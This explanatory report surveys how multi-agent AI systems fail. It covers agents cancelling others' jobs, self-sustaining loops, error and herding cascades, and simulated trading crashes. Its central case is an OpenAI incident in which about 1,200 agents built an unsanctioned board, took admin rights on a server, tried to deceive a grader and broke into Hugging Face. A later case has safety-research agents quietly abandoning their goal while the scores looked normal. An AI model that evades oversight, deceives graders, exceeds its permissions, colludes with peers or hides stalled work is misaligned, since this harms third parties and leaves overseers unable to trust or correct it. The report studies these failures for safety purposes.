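Little of this was runaway activity. Under the shared token budget, the most common problem in large teams was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four users to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished. The budget was too small for all the jobs, and no agent took responsibility for deciding which mattered most.

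Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models interfered with other agents, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable work. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

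The group orders failed largely because the harness showed agents their messages late. In 94–99% of completed team runs, the messages sent to the agent that placed the order included the user's request. But the request was in the model's context in only 47–67% of those runs, because an agent could place the order before the harness had shown it the latest messages. Orders met the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't. Agents also made changes that directly violated the request in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model.

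Each environment needed its own fix. For the token budget, it helped to add a lead agent with no jobs of its own and tell it to rank everyone's work by value. For the software release, giving the agents the release manager's order of priority was enough, except that Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last item. At the clinic, agents had been offering urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Sonnet 5's success rose from 65.3% to 91.8% when the agents were told to book these patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

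For group orders, having a lead agent that alone could check out rescued 47.4% of Opus 5's failed runs, about the same as running them again. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its pending messages rescued 73.1%. House rules against overriding other users or checking out early improved the Claude teams' results, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator, and the overrides continued. The block worked better than the rules, probably because an agent can't follow a rule about a message it hasn't seen.

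### Causes the cases share

The most obvious cause is a missing stopping condition. The e-mail agent had no definition of a finished message, Ash's programs had no end date, and each of the three rival agents considered the migration complete only while the other two had failed. A time limit would have stopped all of these, but it would have stopped useful work too. It is harder to write a condition that an agent can check and that its own activity doesn't keep resetting.

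Agents also knew too little about one another. Flux didn't recognise its own messages, and the migrating agents had to infer from the damage that other agents existed. But more communication doesn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5's teams did better with only the calendar and shared patient notes (81.0%) than when they could also message each other directly (69.5%). The notes put the facts where an agent would need them, whereas messages went to particular agents.

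The third cause is authority to undo another agent's work, which determines how far a misunderstanding can escalate. If each migrating agent could have written only to its own copy of the program, they would have produced three finished versions for someone to choose from, and would have had little to retaliate against. But authority alone doesn't start a conflict. Opus 5 had the tools to cancel other users' jobs in every budget run and never used them without consent.

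Of these studies, only *Worse Together* removes individual causes and measures the difference, and it does so only with the checkout block and some of the instructions. The evidence for the roles of the stopping condition and the authority to undo work comes mainly from tracing events step by step.

### Are the set-ups too artificial?

A sceptic could object that researchers built these situations to go wrong. They asked for loops in *Agents of Chaos*, gave three agents contradictory orders in the migration experiment, and made resources scarce in *Worse Together*. Real owners generally want their agents to succeed, and they can step in.

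The objection is right about frequency, because none of the studies can be used to estimate how likely an owner is to see a loop next week. The migration experiment also used three copies of one model in every episode. Anthropic's other experiments found that copies tend to make the same choices, so a mixed group might escalate less, or might find it harder to agree on a truce. Nobody was watching the agents during the experiment, either. In an ordinary company, somebody would probably notice within an afternoon that the live service kept changing language, though perhaps not if it happened overnight.

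This objection is weaker when applied to the mechanisms. Nobody designed the e-mail loop, which came from an instruction many owners would give. Anthropic based the migration experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployment, although it gives no details of that case. Agents also already share resources. Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order, and to Slack channels where agents from different companies work alongside a whole team.

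Similar failures also occur in systems built for other purposes. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) analyses more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identifies 14 kinds of failure in system design, coordination between agents and the checking of results. Shapira and colleagues cite it as evidence of circular exchanges and spiralling token use in all seven. Its models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. Still, its findings make it unlikely that the loops are due only to one laboratory's set-up or to OpenClaw.

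## How did unsanctioned behaviour spread among 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to write to each other. Within five days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had attacked the agents or told them to do this.

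Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reconstructed the spread from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The three investigators expect some errors remain, so many of their counts are best treated as estimates.

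### Notes on a shared server

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and most had no direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server. The agents could write to this server as well as read from it, which made it an unintended shared channel.

On 12 May, during a training run, one agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such contact usually begins when an agent leaves a note or file in an outside system, often as a reminder to itself, and the next agent to find it infers that other agents are present.

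In May and June the agents shared one login for the server OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they could read and post notes there without breaking into anything. By late May they were using the notes to share ways to reach the internet.

Late on 4 July the server became unavailable under sustained agent traffic. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that traffic came from the notes. Staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator rights on the server. On 6 July staff replaced the server with a fresh copy, which erased the notes as a side effect, and testing resumed the next day.

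This didn't erase what the agents had learned in training. Most of the agents involved in July ran on a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained while the old notes were accumulating. Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Contact with other agents sometimes helped, so the training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July. If so, the habit could pass from earlier agents to later ones through the model itself, which cleaning up a server would not prevent.

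### The second board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and many ran for days.

On 8 July one agent concluded, after hours of work, that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents' activity on the package server, and at about 23:00 UTC it posted a request for ideas. Other agents soon found the request and replied. Wijk and colleagues give these figures for the board that grew from it:

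| Time since the first message | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| 5 days (end of 13 July) | About 1,200 | More than 70,000, including files |

The board's membership did not grow faster and faster, as it would have in a branching process with R well above 1. About 13 agents an hour joined in the first six hours, and about 10 an hour joined on average over the rest of the period, with some bursts. Many of the later members came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so part of the rise reflects how many agents were running rather than how attractive the board was.

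Most agents seem to have found the board on their own, while searching the server for anything that might help with their tasks. In the loop equation, these arrivals behave more like the outside input u than like the gain g. Existing members still mattered because newcomers found their messages, and an agent has more reason to stay on a board full of answers than on one with a single request for help.

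Chance probably mattered too. Some agents had started a different board on the same server about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. The earlier board attracted far less traffic, and Wijk and colleagues don't explain why.

Chance also affected which habits spread on the main board. When the list of messages became unwieldy, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent appears to have had the same idea independently. This time a few others used the mailbox, more mailboxes appeared, and eventually an agent explicitly copied the practice.

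Most of the agents never joined the board. OpenAI has withheld the exact number it launched, but if it launched at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined.

### Which agents joined

Most of the agents that joined were stuck on their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

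The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is more than the 22% that no OpenAI model had solved. The gap may exist because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, or the estimate may be too high.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text an agent could produce while working on a problem. OpenAI had given the agents a wide range of allowances, some far larger than its customers can use. An agent with a larger allowance has more time to exhaust the sensible approaches and start probing its surroundings. The effect of a larger allowance is hard to separate from the effect of a hopeless task, since an agent with a hopeless task also tends to keep going until its allowance runs out. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied can't be used to separate them, because almost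 all come from agents that used the board, with no comparison group of agents that stayed away.

The agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July and received full marks, but they kept working for days. Within about four hours of the first message, they had a shortcut that gave the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answer, and they spent much of their later effort trying to deceive it. Unlike Ash's background programs in *Agents of Chaos*, which kept running because they had no stopping condition, these agents had one but didn't know they had met it.

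Training probably also contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate using an official tool that lets agents divide up a task. The tool wasn't available in these tests, and OpenAI believes the model generalised from it to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, rose sharply. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the tool.

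The shared login explains the notes from May and June but not the July board. By then, OpenAI had removed the login from new workloads, and agents could post on the new board without logging in.

### From the board to Hugging Face

Participation in the intrusion spread differently from membership of the board. Early on 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. A second agent repeated this and posted the result, and hundreds of others then abandoned what they were doing to take part. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. In the two days after the first agent got in, the agents reached parts of the company's production infrastructure and some of its private data and code.

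The spread of an attack on Hugging Face looks much more like contagion. The agents had been on the board for hours or days without joining the attack, and most of them changed course soon after another agent's success appeared there. But they may also have changed course together because the same news was useful to them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 25 as directly assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help peers. Nobody checked these labels closely. If accurate, they suggest that most agents joined because they thought it would help with their own task, and that few needed to be told to join.

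About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same research model, and most had the same problem, so they were likely to react alike.

Approval from other agents also mattered. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One settled the question by noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway. Another was hesitating over the same doubt when a message on the board told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents adopting goals from one another.

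Agents could also use the board to restrain one another. One agent asked the others for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan, saying it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. At least one agent that came across the attack recognised it as malicious and decided to stay out. Such cases were rare and did little to slow the attack.

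### A few agents organised the rest

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. The founder, whose allowance was running down, handed its notes to the new agent, which had much more left. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the successor "the new boss". While it was active, it posted roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the successor.

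This uneven spread resembles superspreading in epidemics. But people who infect many others usually do so without trying, whereas the successor was deliberately looking for ways to delegate. Removing it on 10 July might have slowed the projects without ending them, because it wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face and other coordinators had taken over much of the work by then.

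The handover also shows how the work continued after individual agents' runs ended. A run ends when the agent uses up its allowance or submits an answer. The coordinators had recruiters find agents near the end of their runs and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Some agents resisted, and others on the board pressed them to keep their word. Several agents crashed or ended their runs this way. Many had already seen the shortcut's answer and believed the grader would fail them for it, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The results of their experiments stayed on the board for agents that arrived later.

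### Why activity fell on 12 and 13 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. None of the eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues' classifier ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack was still running after early that morning. The cause is unknown. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, rather than that they all ran out of allowance together.

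The agents were also losing interest in Hugging Face, because they had found nothing there to help with the grader. Activity on the board had already fallen considerably by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

So the decline isn't good evidence that a spread like this stops on its own. The largest drop came when most of the active members disappeared, and there is no sign that the agents as a group reconsidered what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

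The process had not died out. In the epidemic models, a case stops infecting others once it recovers, but a message on a server stays readable after its author has gone. Later agents found the board again and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left on the server and used it to regain control there. The next day, OpenAI began shutting down the places where the agents had been posting.

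This makes R hard to define for the incident. R would seem to have fallen well below 1 if it were calculated from 12 to 13 July alone. But if the count includes agents that read the same messages a week later, some of the earlier agents were still affecting others long after they themselves had stopped running.

### A rare confluence or a pattern?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, models that persist over long periods and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself, and it builds systems in which agents talk to each other to divide up a single task. It says the problem in July was that agents with different tasks communicated through a channel nobody had approved.

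The membership figures support much of this. Nearly all the tasks under discussion were ones no model had solved, participation rose with effort, and most of the agents never joined. Without those tasks, far fewer agents would probably have joined.

The word "rare" is harder to accept. The test was already known to include impossible tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. Agents had improvised a board in May during a task unrelated to hacking, and on 8 July they started two within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues add that such boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. This board was unusual for how large it became and how far its members went.

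Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, puts more weight on how the agents behaved once they had found each other. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she says that the overwhelming majority of active members had impossible tasks, but that some with solvable ones also joined. One of these had solved its task properly, then used the result to confirm that the shortcut worked. She also emphasises the agents that gave up their own chances for the group, and the different model whose agents continued the work on 19 July. The broken benchmark explains why agents sought help, but not why others helped them without needing help themselves.

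Cotra says the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", and OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot". They disagree about how much of the unsanctioned behaviour would disappear if the tests were fixed. OpenAI's account of which agents joined is persuasive, but Cotra's points are more relevant to what a future group might do if something other than an impossible task brought it together.

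OpenAI's strongest evidence that instructions and surrounding software affect an agent's behaviour comes from a later experiment. The July agents worked with light, generic standing instructions and without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. Using the harness and standing instructions of Codex, its commercial coding product, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline without retraining the model.

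The result is preliminary. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the July agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell which part of the change made the difference. The test measures attacks on infrastructure, not how readily an agent joins a board that others have already filled with answers and requests. If joining fell by the same factor of 100, the 1,200 members would become about 12. That is still enough to keep a board going, but far fewer agents would have been available for the projects that followed.

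## How do errors and herding spread through a population of agents?

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after another agent correctly reported that it had worked. In everyday work, agents also pass on mistakes, preferences and doubts, which can spread without anyone planting them or any agent trying to spread them.

An ordinary output can start a cascade because other agents trust it, because they copy the choice behind it, or because every copy of the same model produces the same output at the same time. How to stop the cascade depends on the cause, because cutting a connection keeps a false report from reaching other agents but doesn't stop agents that would each make the same mistake on their own.

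### A mistake that other agents trust

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks single false claims through teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks. It counts an agent as having adopted a claim if the agent states it or relies on it in its work, but not if the agent mentions it only to reject it.

Their model works in rounds. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has one chance, with probability β, of convincing each agent that reads its output. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, through forgetting or correction. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then

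sᵢ next round = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)],

where Π multiplies together one term for each agent j whose output agent i reads. The square bracket is the probability that at least one of them gets the claim across. While few agents hold the claim, the equation behaves like the loops with a gain described earlier, and the claim gains ground if β times the spectral radius of the network exceeds δ.

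Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the spread they observed in four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chance of passing on, per link (β) | Chance of dropping the claim (δ) | Final share of agents holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh, with many links between agents | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

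Almost all agents in the mesh end up accepting the claim, even though its links are the weakest, because they hear it from several neighbours. At β = 0.37, one neighbour convinces an agent 37% of the time, and four together convince it 84% of the time. Correction has little effect in any network. Even at the highest fitted value of δ, half the agents would take about 27 rounds to drop the claim if none were convinced again.

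The spectral radius can be misleading. It is zero in a strictly one-way chain, because nothing returns to an earlier agent, but a claim can still travel the whole length of the chain. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and advise against treating it as a calibrated measure of risk.

Researchers compared six frameworks by giving the first agent in each team an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams where some agents were assigned to review the work. The error spread to all agents within two or three steps in star and mesh networks, but moved one agent at a time in chains.

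The agents in this experiment had good reason to trust the mistake. The notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, and an agent that doubted every line of its instructions would be of little use. The experiment is a fair model of a stale configuration file or an out-of-date company guide, but we can't infer much from it about what happens when an agent says something wrong mid-conversation.

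How far a mistake spread also depended heavily on where it began. In the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a mistake that began with the supervising agent reached the whole team, since nothing in the arrangement protected the team from it. A mistake that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the supervisor accepted it first.

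Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to reverse as other work builds on them. In one workflow, about one round of contaminated work had accumulated when they intervened at the second step, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth. The argument is plausible, but this measure only counts how much work needs correcting, which would grow with time even if every late correction succeeded.

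A group of agents can also settle on a wrong answer even when everything its members say is true. Anthropic divided the facts of a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. In the group discussions, agents repeated what everyone already knew and either didn't mention their own information or didn't press it once the others seemed to agree.

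### Copying the crowd

Agents may also copy others' choices without learning the reasons for them. Suppose two songs are equally good and each starts with one recommendation. If every new agent recommends a song with probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far, either song's long-run share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, and a few early choices decide the outcome. If half the agents instead ignore the counts and choose at random, each song's share eventually drifts back to 50%.

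Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of copying on people in the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006. Participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online worlds. In some worlds they saw how often others had downloaded each song, and in one they saw no download counts. When the counts were visible, popular songs attracted more downloads, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds.

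*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, by researchers at Cornell and Stanford, repeats the design with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. The 48 songs consisted only of titles and lyrics and were newly generated, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Each agent had a persona with its own favourite genres. It looked at the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

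For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs independently. The rest chose one after another in sixteen worlds of 720 agents each. In eight worlds, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the other eight, they saw the same counts with the most popular songs listed first, which the study calls strong influence. The agents exchanged no messages, so they could influence each other only through the counts and the order of the list.

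With every model, the counts pulled recommendations away from what independent agents preferred. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the models' average shift was about nine times people's with counts alone and about four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far.

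Early luck had lasting effects. Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for all 13 models and for people. With counts alone, it held for 12 models but not for people.

The agents differed most clearly from people in how their choices changed over time. The researchers split each world's history in half and checked whether later choices agreed better with the independent ranking than earlier ones. Among people, they did in 15 of 16 worlds. With counts alone, for example, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among agents, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Early favourites therefore tended to keep their lead, though a longer run might have corrected this.

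The human and agent figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks differed. People listened to real songs and downloaded as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to sample exactly four. When the researchers let agents sample up to twelve, the herding weakened but didn't disappear. Nobody has yet tested people on the agents' version of the task, so part of the gap may come from the task. Another known difference probably made the gap look smaller. People tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list, and most of the models barely did, so some of the human "herding" under strong influence was probably an effect of list position.

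More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, a general intelligence score correlated at −0.85 with how far a model shifted under strong influence. All 13 are now some way behind the best models, so current ones would probably herd less on a similar task. But models that shifted less weren't reliably better at recovering, and operators who run thousands of agents have a reason to choose small, cheap models.

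### When every agent has the same idea

Agents can make the same choices without observing each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents free to choose any subject repeatedly wrote stories called "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

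Mistakes can do more harm when agents make them together. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of making a bad decision, an average of one will make it, and the chance that more than ten do is negligible. If all 100 always decide identically, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them make the bad decision. Testing a single agent wouldn't reveal the difference, because its chance of making the bad decision is 1% in both cases.

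Herding can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, a few dozen programs could make that many requests in under an hour. Asking more often improves an agent's chance of getting the next free slot, but the advantage disappears when all the others do the same. An agent that then slows down is less likely to get a slot.

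Similarity can also make agents cooperate when they shouldn't. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, where each seller set its own price and could see the others'.

Outside a laboratory, agents will have different owners, instructions and histories, and many will run on different models. Anthropic expects their behaviour to vary more than it did in these experiments, though still less than people's would in the same situation.

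### A doubt in a shared notebook

It is often hard to tell whether agents have copied one another or merely think alike. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) retells a case from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 in which both may have happened. Several agents doing safety research shared a notebook. One became uneasy because the task seemed to amount to improving datasets so that they would get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine the existing ones, and it wrote this decision in the notebook.

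Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal throughout. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had quietly given up the original goal.

The notebook preserved the decision, as the message board did for OpenAI's agents in July, and the next agent may take a written decision with reasons as settled policy. But later agents with the same training might have expressed the same unease without reading the notebook. Hiding it from some of them would have distinguished between the two explanations. There were also too few agents, and their number was reported too vaguely, to estimate R.

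Here a doubt spread among the agents and held work back, nearly the opposite of the July case, in which agents' approval of one another helped them past their doubts about an attack. This outcome is less reassuring than it may seem to some readers, because the agents didn't tell anyone in charge, and the people running the project spent three days believing that the work was going ahead.

### Two crashes

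Stock markets had fast, automated participants that react to each other long before language models existed, and they offer two well-documented cascades.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour, briefly erasing nearly a trillion dollars. US regulators traced the start to one large investor's automated program for selling stock-index futures. The program set its selling rate by the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The sharp price movements also drove away many of the usual buyers, so each sale moved the price further. Prices began to recover after a five-second halt in futures trading.

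On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Automated systems sold stocks in response to that one post, and Wang and Saxena estimate that the market lost $136 billion within minutes. The falling prices gave other traders, human and automated, a reason to sell. The AP and the White House denied the report, and prices soon recovered.

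Most of the damage in the 2010 crash came from feedback, as selling changed the market in ways that caused more selling. The 2013 crash instead began when a single message reached many programs that were set up to react to it in the same way. Feedback then added to the fall.

### A simulated market of trading agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether language models would react in these two ways. They gave three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, various market situations in which the model held 300 shares. In some, an unsourced headline announced an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

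Falling prices without a headline affected the agents differently. Luna never traded in response. DeepSeek sold after steep falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

The models also received the Associated Press tweet, with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna almost always held, usually saying the report needed confirmation. When the tweet included Obama's name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, down from 96%. When it didn't sell, it usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about this hoax without becoming much more sceptical of others.

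Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Ordinary traders buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above. Each sale moves the price further when the market is turbulent, as in 2010. Each agent decides once every four minutes, which is how long a popular trading agent took in their tests. These are the average deepest falls with 400 agents:

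| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Moderate sale by an outside trader | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Large outside sale, as in 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna's agents show only one of the two mechanisms. They crash the market after a headline because they all sell within the same four minutes, but they don't add to a fall that someone else has started because they don't react to prices. DeepSeek's agents crash the market after a headline and also add to falls that others start.

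The number of agents mattered more than the averages might suggest. After the headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200, so a test with 100 agents would have looked safe.

Making the agents less alike raised this threshold but did not remove it. When each agent traded on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Mixing the three models hardly reduced crashes after the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Giving the agents five investor personalities cut the crash rate with 200 agents to 4% of runs, but with 400 the market crashed every time. It also introduced momentum traders, which sell because prices are falling, so Luna's agents began to deepen crashes that others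 had started.

One of the worst results came from a simple rule that required no model. Wang and Saxena gave each agent a stop-loss, a standing order to sell everything once its loss reached 3%, and the price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. A stop-loss can protect a single investor, but because every agent had one, the first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits, and their sales did the same to others, much as in Watts's threshold model.

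The simulation is simple, and its agent counts apply to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to trade the same share in the same way. Most agents in the simulation followed a table of probabilities, but crashes were just as frequent when Wang and Saxena let Luna itself make each decision in the minutes after the headline. The simulated market also had no professional traders who could spot a false headline and bet against it.

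### Where the comparison with markets fails

A team of agents writing a report has no equivalent of the traders who profit by correcting a market's mistakes. When a share worth $100 sells for $91, traders buy it because it is a bargain, and their purchases bring the price back up. An agent that finds an error in the shared notes usually gains nothing by tracing it through the other agents' work, and may not have a known value, like the $100, to check it against.

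The selling pressure in Wang and Saxena's headline crash also ends after one round, because an agent that has sold its 300 shares can't sell them again. An agent can repeat a false claim any number of times, so the market comparison may understate how long cascades last among other kinds of agents.

The damage also differs. Prices soon recovered in both historical crashes, although people who had sold at the bottom still lost money. If agents delete files or write a week of code based on a wrong assumption, correcting the assumption doesn't restore the lost work.

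A market crash is closer to the worst case for a population of agents than to the usual one, because a price is unusually good at spreading a disturbance. Everyone watches the same number, and every trade changes it. Most agents share far less. They read different messages, pause to work between them and often have nothing to do with one another.

### Groups that absorb errors

Plain mistakes often don't spread. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into the messages of the same six frameworks and checked whether the finished work was wrong. Claims stated plainly almost never led to wrong results. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where 47% of results were wrong. When the claims were made to look credible, 77–100% of results were wrong in five of the frameworks, but only 32–52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI and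 did much worse, so the way a framework routes and endorses messages must matter too.

The evidence that peer review stops errors from spreading is mixed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one mistake in five. If they err independently, both miss only one in 25. If both rely on the same outdated notice, the second catches nothing the first missed, which may be why the review roles in Xie and colleagues' teams didn't stop the notice about the data source. Reviewers need a source of information that the error hasn't reached.

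Anthropic used peer review in a search for security flaws. Forty-five agents shared a forum and checked one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Anthropic doesn't report how many false findings the reviewers caught, so the result can't be credited to the review. The task probably also helped, because an agent that overlooks one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search.

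Overlapping sources help agents catch errors if the agents compare them. In another Anthropic experiment, one agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the two Sonnet models fell to 62%.

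In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use a model from sociology to study what makes a group hard to sway. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of the agents it listens to. The weight on the original opinion is the agent's stubbornness. They report that the model closely matches how opinions change in groups of language models.

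Agents are harder to sway when they are stubborn, meaning that they keep some weight on their original views. Suppose ten honest agents start out rejecting a claim, and an eleventh supports it and never changes its mind. In each round, every honest agent listens equally to the other ten agents and gives no weight to its own previous view. If the honest agents have no stubbornness, they all eventually accept the claim fully. If they put a weight of 10% on their original view, they end up 47% of the way towards accepting it, and with 30% they end up 19% of the way. Adding honest agents also helps. With twenty of them instead of ten, and a stubbornness of 10%, they end up 31% of the way towards accepting the claim.

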